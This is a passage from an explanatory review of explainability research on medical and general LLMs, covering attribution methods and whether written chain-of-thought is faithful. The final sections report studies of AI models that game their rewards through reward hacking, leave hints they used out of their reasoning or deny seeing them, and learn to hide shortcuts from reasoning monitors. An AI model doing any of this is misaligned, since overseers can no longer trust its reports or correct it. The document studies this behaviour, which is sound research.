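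Their definition of interpretability is stricter and requires retracing the inner mechanics of the model's reasoning. The three papers they describe under this heading do not clearly do that. One assessed the reasoning behind ChatGPT's answers to 119 public health questions, but OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so outside researchers have to rely on what it writes. Another linked radiologists' findings to the images they describe, which helps a physician follow a report. The third used embeddings from GPT-3, which are vectors the model computes from text, to group patients with similar prescriptions. It used numbers from inside a model, but to learn about patients rather than about the model. Leiser and colleagues do not describe the other two papers, so as many as two of the 114, and possibly none, examined a model's internal workings in the way interpretability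 researchers mean.

Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, report that "remarkably few studies" investigate how medical LLMs reason. They define this "reasoning behaviour" as the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion, and treat research on it as equivalent to explainable AI. Much of the work they discuss prompts or trains models to write out intermediate steps. Those steps may not describe the real cause of an answer, so a review that assumes this equivalence can count a paper as explaining a model when it has only made the model write more.

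Even "faithfulness" means different things in different fields. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends a drug for high blood pressure, and proposes testing the faithfulness of its explanation by comparing it with clinical guidelines. This is a sensible check on whether the explanation is good medicine. But a model could pass by reciting the guideline even if it recommended the drug because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt.

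The numbers from these reviews therefore cannot be added up or averaged:

| Review | Sample | Object of the count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiser and colleagues | 114 papers on LLMs in health care | Papers on explainability or interpretability, including citations and self-explanation | 16 |
| Busch and colleagues | 89 studies of LLMs for patients | Studies that call the models black boxes | 12 |
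| Khosravi and colleagues | 81 studies of LLM limitations in health | Studies cited for a lack of transparency | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 83 machine-learning studies in kidney care | Studies with any interpretability analysis | 51 |
| Said | 232 search results on recommender systems | Papers in which an LLM writes explanations | 6 |

### Why medicine might require explanations

One reason is professional responsibility. Khosravi and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its output, and three papers in the scoping review by Leiser and colleagues discuss the need for regulation, including who is accountable when a model gets a diagnosis or treatment wrong. A doctor who is accountable needs reasons to give to a patient, a colleague or a court. The doctor can defend a prescription that a model suggested by citing the guideline and the patient's test results,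 without describing what happened inside the model.

Explanations might also expose errors. Sim and Chen argue that when a model and a clinician disagree, the model's reasoning would let the clinician see where they differ and whether the model has made a logical mistake. This is perhaps the most practical argument for explanations, and the one that depends most on their being faithful. If the written reasoning is sound but played no part in producing the answer, checking it may reassure the clinician about an answer the model reached in another way. Citations are less vulnerable here, because a clinician can open the source and check whether it supports the claim, however the model found it.

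Mesinovic and colleagues expect explanations to increase trust and so help bring LLMs into clinics, as do Sim and Chen. But in the review by Khosravi and colleagues, nine studies warn that users may rely on LLMs too much, while five criticize a lack of transparency. A persuasive explanation could worsen overreliance while appearing to fix the lack of transparency.

The last argument is legal. Mesinovic and colleagues cite the GDPR, national health laws and a legal analysis by Mourby and colleagues, who conclude that clinicians must understand the medically relevant factors behind an output even when it is only a recommendation. Mesinovic and colleagues add that AI tools for diagnosing diabetic eye disease performed satisfactorily but met objections because clinicians could not explain the tools' decisions well enough. A true list of the symptoms and test results that affected an output might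 meet the requirement Mourby and colleagues describe, without anyone needing to know what each attention head does.

Mesinovic and colleagues ask for more explanation as the risk of a use increases. For paperwork such as discharge summaries, which they consider low-risk, they ask only for basic traceability. Material for patients should come with explanations suited to the reader's literacy. A model that advises clinicians should give its reasons step by step and check them against guidelines. For a system that sorts patients by urgency or suggests treatment on its own, they want full transparency and the ability to audit it. This scale makes the demand easier to defend, since few people would require an explanation of a neural network that only formats letters. But nobody can yet meet the requirements for the highest-risk uses with an LLM.

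### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The main reply to requiring explainability is that medicine does not require it of its other tools. Doctors recommend paracetamol although pharmacologists still disagree about how it relieves pain, and they used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism. Trials and long experience showed that these drugs help and how often they cause harm. By the same standard, if patients do better when their doctors use a certain model, withholding it until someone can explain it would hurt patients. Even Mesinovic and colleagues, who want explainability to be a requirement, also call for rigorous validation. In support, they cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who describe current approaches to explainable AI in health care as a "false hope" in their paper's title.

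The reply depends on trials, and the reviewers found very few. Only one of the 89 patient-care studies that Busch and colleagues collected was randomized. Wang and colleagues found no prospective clinical validation among the 83 machine-learning studies on kidney disease, and five of the seven LLM studies reported no formal validation. Only 5% of the studies in the review by Bedi and colleagues used real patient data, so most of the evidence on medical LLMs up to early 2024 was closer to exam results than to a drug trial. A high score on licensing questions does not establish that patients benefit, so people who reject the demand for explanations do not yet have the evidence that is supposed to replace those explanations.

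In one of the kidney studies, Jin and colleagues ran a pilot randomized trial with 35 dialysis patients in which GPT-4 wrote personal nutrition plans. After 12 weeks, the patients' prealbumin, a blood protein that doctors use as a sign of nutrition, had improved significantly. The researchers could measure this without knowing how GPT-4 composes a nutrition plan. The trial was small and measured a laboratory value instead of health itself, but larger trials could measure health directly.

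Drugs and LLMs also differ in ways that weaken the analogy. A drug's composition stays the same after approval, whereas companies replace or retrain their models every few months, and the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Mesinovic and colleagues describe how regulators already struggle with medical software that changes after approval. Doctors may learn little about a new version from a trial of the old one. An explanation of the old version may also be out of date, so frequent updates are a stronger argument for tests that hospitals can repeat cheaply each time than for explanations.

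A more serious difference is that a trial measures how patients do on average, while a doctor using an LLM gets an answer about one patient and can often still reject it. Paracetamol comes with no reasoning to check, but a model's recommendation may rest on a misread test result or an invented study, and a doctor who can see this may prevent the harm even if the model is right 95% of the time. The analogy with drugs is therefore an argument against requiring doctors to understand a model's mechanism before they use it, but doctors still have good reason to want evidence for each answer. Knowledge of the mechanism would be most useful for rare diseases and unusual patients that no trial included, because doctors then have no past results to go by.

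## How can an output be traced to the prompt or the training data?

A doctor checking an answer, or a developer correcting it, can start by asking whether it depended on particular words in the prompt or particular examples in the training data. For prompts, the usual approach is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the output. Researchers developed the best-known attribution methods for classifiers, which output a label and a score, and the methods are easiest to understand there.

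### Dividing the credit between two words

Suppose a classifier scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and one review contains the words "not" and "good". The score is 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with "good" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.1 with both. Together, the two words lower the score by 0.4.

The simplest way to divide this change is to delete one word at a time. Deleting "not" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives "not" an effect of -0.8. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives "good" an effect of -0.3. The two effects add up to -1.1, nearly three times the actual change, because each deletion breaks up the phrase "not good", so the phrase's effect is counted twice.

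The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids the double counting. It was meant for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Applied to text, it adds the words one at a time in every possible order, records how much the score changes as each word arrives, and averages the changes:

| Order of adding | Change due to "not" | Change due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8 | 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4 |
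| "not", then "good" | 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1 | 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3 |
| Average | -0.45 | 0.05 |

The two averages sum to -0.4, as they should. For an input with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the words in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before $i$.

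In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only way to assign each feature a number while meeting three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Shapley values can still hide how words interact. Alone, "good" adds 0.4 and "not" subtracts 0.1. Combining them subtracts a further 0.7, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two words, leaving "good" with 0.05. A reader who sees only the 0.05 cannot tell whether "good" hardly matters or has two large effects that nearly cancel.

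The proof also takes $v$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide what it means for a word to be absent, and that this decision affects the scores. One can delete the word, replace it with a blank, or average over other words that could have appeared there. Deletion often leaves text unlike anything in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues note that a model can stay highly confident even when the remaining text is nonsense. Some of a word's score may then reflect how the model handles garbled text.

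### SHAP and LIME

Each word can be present or absent, so $n$ words have $2^n$ subsets, and the exact formula needs the model's score for every one. That means four runs of the model for two words, 1,048,576 for twenty, and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee proposed, therefore estimates the values. It can average over a random sample of orders, but their Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer runs. It scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word, giving a subset of $s$ words the weight

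$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the complete text, which forces the linear model to match the real model's output on both. If the sample included every subset, the coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values.

LIME, which is slightly older, also fits a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random words from a text, run the classifier on each altered version, and fit the linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. They limit the linear model to a few words so that people can read it.

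How quickly the weight should fall off is a matter of judgement, and the choice can change the explanation. If all four versions of the "not good" review count equally, the coefficients are -0.45 and 0.05, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted model then predicts 0.275 for the full review, while the classifier gives 0.1. If nearly all the weight goes to the versions closest to the original, the coefficients approach -0.8 and -0.3, and "good" becomes a negative word. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's explanations have several sources of uncertainty, which users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the text being explained.

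LIME can nevertheless expose a bad model that has high test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

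Both methods treat the model as a black box and only require running it many times and reading a score, so they work through a company's interface if it returns probabilities. They don't show how the model used a word and, like the exact Shapley value, they don't give a separate score to combinations such as "not good".

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to find which words affect a model's output in combination. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, SPEX, could find groups of up to five interacting words in a text of 100, but it needed about 20,000 runs of the model. The researchers noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers trained a set of trees to imitate the model's scores on masked texts and read the combinations off the trees. The new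 method matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It also reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a method that scores words singly. For a page of text, it may be the only practical way to find that two distant words jointly affect the output.

### Integrated gradients

Anyone with the model's weights can use gradients to attribute an output to words in the prompt without deleting any. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a number in the input changes slightly. In a language model, these numbers are the entries of the token vectors, and software can compute the gradients for all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

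A gradient describes only small changes, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

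$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral well, although Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 for a translation system. When they applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, they found that it had learned sensible cues such as "how many" but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

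The baseline determines what the attributions explain. In the review example, a baseline without either word scores 0.5, so the attributions sum to -0.4. A baseline that blanks out only "not" scores 0.9, so the whole change of -0.8 goes to "not", and "good" gets zero because it is the same in both inputs. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the review scores lower than a neutral text and the second explains why it scores lower than one that says "good".

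For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every token vector is zero. This baseline doesn't correspond to any text, but they found that it works and suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Zhao and colleagues report that the criteria for a good baseline remain unclear, and that the points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real words either, which has led researchers to try other paths.

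Mathematical guarantees do not settle which method to use. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3, each with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, since it alone limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are uniquely justified, and offer other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. Like single-word Shapley values, integrated gradients don't show how inputs interact or what logic the network uses to combine them.

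### The dispute over attention maps

A transformer's attention weights resemble an attribution, and an attention map displays them as shading over words or lines between words. Anyone with access to the activations can produce the map with almost no extra computation.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They used older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and have a single attention step near the end. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had a correlation of only 0.37 with the ranking by gradients, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For one negative review, the network placed much of its attention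 on the word "waste", but a different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", produced the same score of 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand for each review, disconnecting them from the part of the network that computes them. This did not show that any trained network would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had produced by hand. They then gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones (on a measure of accuracy with a maximum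 of 1), so the ordinary weights contained information about which words matter. For distinguishing two types of anemia in hospital records, however, the alternative weights did just as well.

They also found that some tasks did not need attention. A network that sorted news articles scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights for every word, so this task cannot help settle whether attention explains predictions. They concluded that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation", which is not enough for someone who wants to know which words caused a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why anyone would use attention for this purpose when methods such as gradients exist.

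*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate proved neither side right. The debate began with networks that had one attention step, whereas even GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "weekend" also contains information from earlier words, so a large weight on that position may not mean that the word "weekend" mattered.

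Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in models that generate text. They altered four models of up to three billion parameters so that every attention head attended more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. In the two models for which they report figures, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions barely changed in GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models, possibly got worse in the larger one, and showed no net change in the fourth. This suggests that how much attention a word receives is a poor guide to its effect. But the researchers confirmed the rise only for words about five tokens away and measured the models' behaviour at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, which weakens the test.

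Attention gives more useful evidence when it is treated as raw data. For *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. From these results their method, AT2, learned how far to rely on each attention head. In one example, a model had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. The head that AT2 relied on most attended to relevant words, while the one it relied on least attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. AT2's scores were about as good as those from repeated deletion, even for a model on which a plain average of all heads did badly. Attention weights therefore contain information about what influenced an output, but finding out which heads to rely on takes deletion experiments on the same model.

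### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest edit to the input that changes the output. A person refused a loan, for example, may care more about what would have changed the decision than about scores. In the "not good" review, with 0.5 as the border between negative and positive, deleting "not" changes the output to positive by raising the score to 0.9. If "good" is deleted instead, the score only reaches 0.4 and the output stays negative.

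Finding such an edit requires only the ability to run the model, and everyone can understand the result. *Towards Transparent AI* notes that methods of this kind, like integrated gradients, tend to give more faithful and readable explanations for simple models than for language models. One difficulty is that a loan model may have only 20 inputs, while any word in a text can be replaced with thousands of others. A search that checks only some of these edits may miss a smaller one than it finds.

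The edit must also be a change that a person would recognize as a real alternative. The smallest edit that flips a classifier's label may be one that readers hardly notice, like the changes attackers search for. Such an edit would accurately show how the model behaves but would be useless as advice to the applicant. Researchers can have another language model write natural alternatives, as Matton did when testing explanations for bias, but that model may change more than the intended detail.

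Several edits of the same size may each change the decision, and each suggests a different reason for it. An applicant may be told that an extra 2,000 euros of income would have secured the loan, but not that a shorter repayment period would have too. A counterfactual also leaves out factors that contributed to the decision but could not have changed it by themselves.

### When the output is a long text

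A classifier gives one score to explain, but a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so researchers must first decide what to explain. Even for a single token, there are several options. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient methods that can measure a word's effect on the score of the chosen token, on the probabilities of all possible tokens, or on the model's uncertainty.

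One option is to explain every token separately. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text, computing a set of Shapley values for each token of the answer. The resulting table has a row for each part of the input and a column for each answer token. It can show that a model relied on the image for its first few words, then gradually shifted to guessing from the text. But a prompt with 1,000 parts and an answer of 500 tokens would give 500,000 scores, too many to read.

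Most users want to know where a particular claim came from. A method can treat the sentence as a unit, because the probability of a sentence $Y$ given everything before it, $X$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum as its target, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained. *ContextCite* (2024) splits a response into sentences and traces each one to the documents in the prompt. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), *ContextCite* removes random sets of source passages, records how much less probable the response becomes, and fits a linear model that gives most sources a weight of zero. It needs few runs because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources.

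The method keeps the original answer and computes how likely the model would have been to write it without those passages. If the model wrote a new answer in each run, chance differences between answers would distort the scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines systems whose output varies from run to run and shows that some of the Shapley value's guarantees no longer hold for them.

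Even a few dozen extra runs are expensive if a company wants to add sources to millions of answers. AT2 does most of its computation in advance. Its training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs, but it can then attribute a new sentence in less than half the time of a single run. Fitting a new linear model for each response takes at least 32 runs for similar quality. *AttriBoT* tests a smaller model as a stand-in for the large one, which saves money but produces less faithful scores. *TokenShapley* (2025) replaces the LLM with a method that looks up similar passages, which makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values for single tokens. These values are exact for the replacement, so they explain the LLM only as far as the two behave alike.

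Tracing also gets harder as an answer gets longer, because earlier sentences become part of the input for later ones. If the first sentence names a drug and the third gives its dose, the document that led the model to the drug may seem to have little effect on the third sentence, because the name is already there. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) deals with this by estimating how much each token contributes directly to every later one, then following those contributions back through the model's intermediate reasoning to the original image and text. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations with AI agents, where an action may depend on a search result that itself depended on an earlier instruction. An error in one estimate of direct contribution can carry over into everything traced through it.

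None of these scores measures whether a source supports a claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that influence a statement from sources that corroborate it. If a model has learned from its training data that Paris is the capital of France, removing a document that says so from the prompt will hardly change the answer, so the document gets a score near zero even though it supports the claim. A misread document can also get a high score while contradicting the claim. A doctor checking a dose needs a source that supports it, while a developer looking for the cause of an error needs one that influenced it.

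### Influence functions

If the prompt did not supply a fact, the model presumably got it from its training data. The direct way to find out which example was responsible would be to retrain the model without each one in turn, which nobody can afford for an LLM. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the probability of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ would change if one training example $z$ had counted slightly more:

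$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

The first factor is the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that would make the output more likely, and the last is the direction in which learning from $z$ moves them. If the two point the same way, learning from $z$ makes the output more likely. The matrix $H$ between them measures how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. For GPT-2, $H$ would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

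Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more the influential passages resembled the output in meaning and not just in wording. But when a passage mentioned the key phrases in reverse order, its influence fell almost to zero.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a full training set of more than 160 billion tokens for the examples behind the factual statements of a model with eight billion parameters. Their gradient-based method was the best at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples only made a type of answer or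 a common name more likely. As with prompts, the text that influences an output can differ from the text that supports it, although this difference shrank as models became larger.

Influence functions need more access than the other methods here because they require both the model's weights and its training data. Companies that publish a model's weights often don't release the data, in which case only the developer can trace an output this way. The estimates also hold only for small changes around the finished model, and they identify training examples but don't explain what the model learned from them.

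Scores for single training examples can mislead for the same reason as scores for single words. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on a small set of training images and found some pairs that had more influence together than separately, and others that largely duplicated each other. If a false claim appears on 500 web pages in the training data, removing any one page may change nothing, even though the model would not make the claim if all 500 were removed.

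## Is the reasoning a model writes down an explanation of its answer?

Attribution produces scores that someone has to interpret. Asking the model for its reasons is far easier, and it replies in ordinary language. A model can write its reasons before or after its answer, but only reasons written before the answer can have helped produce it.

### Before the answer or after it

If someone asks a chatbot whether a clause in a contract is enforceable, gets the answer "no", and asks why, the model computes its rationale from the question, the "no" and the follow-up. The rationale comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced it, but it could still describe the cause correctly. Attention gives the new tokens access to vectors that the model computed while producing "no", and these may contain traces of how it reached that answer. But a plausible legal argument for "no" is a likely continuation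 of the conversation whatever caused the answer. Claude gave this kind of rationale when it claimed to have carried the 1 in adding 36 and 59.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical chain, the model squares the legs, adds the squares to get 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users can request such steps with an instruction like "think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought without such an instruction.

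A chain of thought could be faithful because the model computes each token from all the earlier ones. Once it has written "13", that number is part of the input for the final sum. Writing also gives the model more steps to work with. In GPT-2, a token's vector passes through only twelve layers before the network has to output something, but a written intermediate result goes back in at the first layer, and the computation can continue from there. For a question $x$, a chain $c$ and an answer $a$, the probability of the answer is

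$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

If the last factor varies a lot from one chain to another, the chain is among the causes of the answer. If it is the same for every chain, the model would have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote.

A model's activations may already determine its answer before it writes any reasoning. When asked for the square root of 144, a model may have memorized that 12 × 12 is 144, and it may also match the question to similar problems in its training data. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which the model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its written reasoning. When one path through a network is blocked, another can take over. Barez and colleagues argue that a text can describe at most one of the many paths that lead to an answer, because a text is a single sequence.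 They concede that the evidence for this comes mainly from small models.

A chain of thought can also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues, some models solved problems they had failed before when they could produce a row of dots before answering, although this worked best with special training. The dots contain no reasoning, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results through attention. So even if a model has to write something before it can answer, it may not need the particular words a reader sees.

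Barez and colleagues count a chain as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they leave out nothing that mattered. In one failure they describe, called silent correction, a model working on the triangle may write that the third side is 16, but then use 13 and get 30. The written steps would give 33, so the model must have reached the right answer using steps it didn't write down. Requiring sound steps makes this definition stricter than the usual idea of faithfulness. If a model made a real mistake and wrote it down, its chain would accurately describe the cause of its answer but would still fail this test.

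### Experiments with planted hints

In an early paper, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), Ye and Durrett reported that the explanations LLMs write can be factually unreliable. A false statement makes an explanation bad but not necessarily unfaithful, because the model may have based its answer on the same mistake. To test faithfulness, researchers have to know something about what caused the answer. For example, they can add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

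In a 2023 study with multiple-choice questions, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for new questions too. They wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, and their accuracy across a set of tasks dropped by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning never mentioned the order of the options.

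These models were not trained to reason at length, and the pattern in the examples was subtle. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer reasoning models with more obvious hints, such as a line in the prompt stating that the answer is C. The models usually chose the hinted answer, including in many cases where they would have chosen another one without the hint. Those cases are the most informative, because a model that answers C either way may have ignored the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time in these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

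In one reported case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended at 4 and included some invented arithmetic. An analysis of the network's internals indicated that the answer came from the hint and that the written steps had little effect on it. A student checking the derivation might have found the bad arithmetic without learning that the hint was the reason for it.

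The rates depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the special training in reasoning. That training seems to help a good deal, but R1's rate was 39% in one test and 59% in the other, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. Hints also make omissions easy to produce, because a model can copy an answer from the prompt without writing any reasoning about it. An influence that required several steps of reasoning might be harder to leave out.

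*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers a wider range of models, with more than 9,000 cases across 11 models. The models almost never mentioned a hint on their own, but they acknowledged it when asked directly. This suggests that information about the hint was available to them but didn't appear in the reasoning. Asking directly is a limited remedy, because the reply is again a rationale given after the answer. It can confirm that a hint was in the prompt, which anyone can see, but it is weak evidence that the hint changed the answer. The paper also describes earlier cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

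Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what happens in a network. When they gave models a larger token budget, the share of cases in which the chain mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90%. Some of the low rates in earlier work may therefore reflect how much text the tests allowed.

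The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues also accept a chain of thought that leaves out some of the computation, if it gives enough insight for the task at hand. The two sides differ on how much an omitted hint matters. It matters a great deal to someone who has to rely on a single answer. If the hint decided the answer and the text gives other reasons, the reader will misunderstand why the model answered as it did, even if every sentence in the text is true.

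### Papers that present written reasoning as interpretability

Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent arXiv papers that use chains of thought in the design of a model or a dataset did this. The share was higher in two fields where errors can be dangerous, with 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. They also report 25% for law, but that is one of only four papers, which is too few to generalize from.

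A typical medical system of this type takes a slice of a chest scan, estimates the likelihood of lung cancer, and writes out steps that lead from the image to the estimate. Its developers describe it as more transparent than a system that outputs only a number. The steps may be plausible because they closely match medical knowledge, but they could look the same if the estimate had depended on a mark left by the scanner.

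The 244 papers were counted for making the claim, though some may also have tested it. Three quarters of the papers didn't make the claim, so most researchers who use chains of thought apparently want only better answers. The result still matters for reviews that count research on explanation. A review that includes every paper with "interpretable" in its abstract will include many of the 244, and its total will rise as reasoning models become more popular.

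### When training penalizes what a model writes

The hint experiments tested finished models, but training can also change how much the written reasoning reveals. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's high-scoring attempts at many tasks. Some attempts score well through a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the shortcut often appears in the model's written reasoning.

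Penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut may teach a model to hide the shortcut while still using it. Baker and colleagues tried something similar, basing part of the reward on a monitor's verdict about the model's reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to stop.

In October 2026, Google published evidence from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini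 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

These percentages are easier to compare as numbers of hacks. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 over the same number of tasks at the end:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
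| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this rough calculation, silent shortcuts quadrupled. Someone who looked only at the wording would have seen a 61% drop and might have concluded that the training was working, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

The main alternative explanation is that models come to mention their shortcuts less often over any long training run. Google has some evidence against this, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not apply to the models people use. By the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

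A penalty of this kind makes a chain of thought a worse explanation, but nobody can detect this by reading it. The text still looks like reasoning and may be more pleasant to read.

### Solving harder problems without writing anything

Some of the change in 2026 came from models that can do more before they write anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, measures how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without written steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a competition-level mathematics student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the test had got beyond problems rated at about six minutes. These times estimate how difficult the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

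If a model can solve a problem without writing, it doesn't need any reasoning it does write to get the answer, though that reasoning may still match the computation. A fair number of exam questions take six minutes or less, and most take 40 minutes or less, so the move from six minutes to 40 has considerably widened the range of questions on which a chain of thought may play no part in producing the answer.

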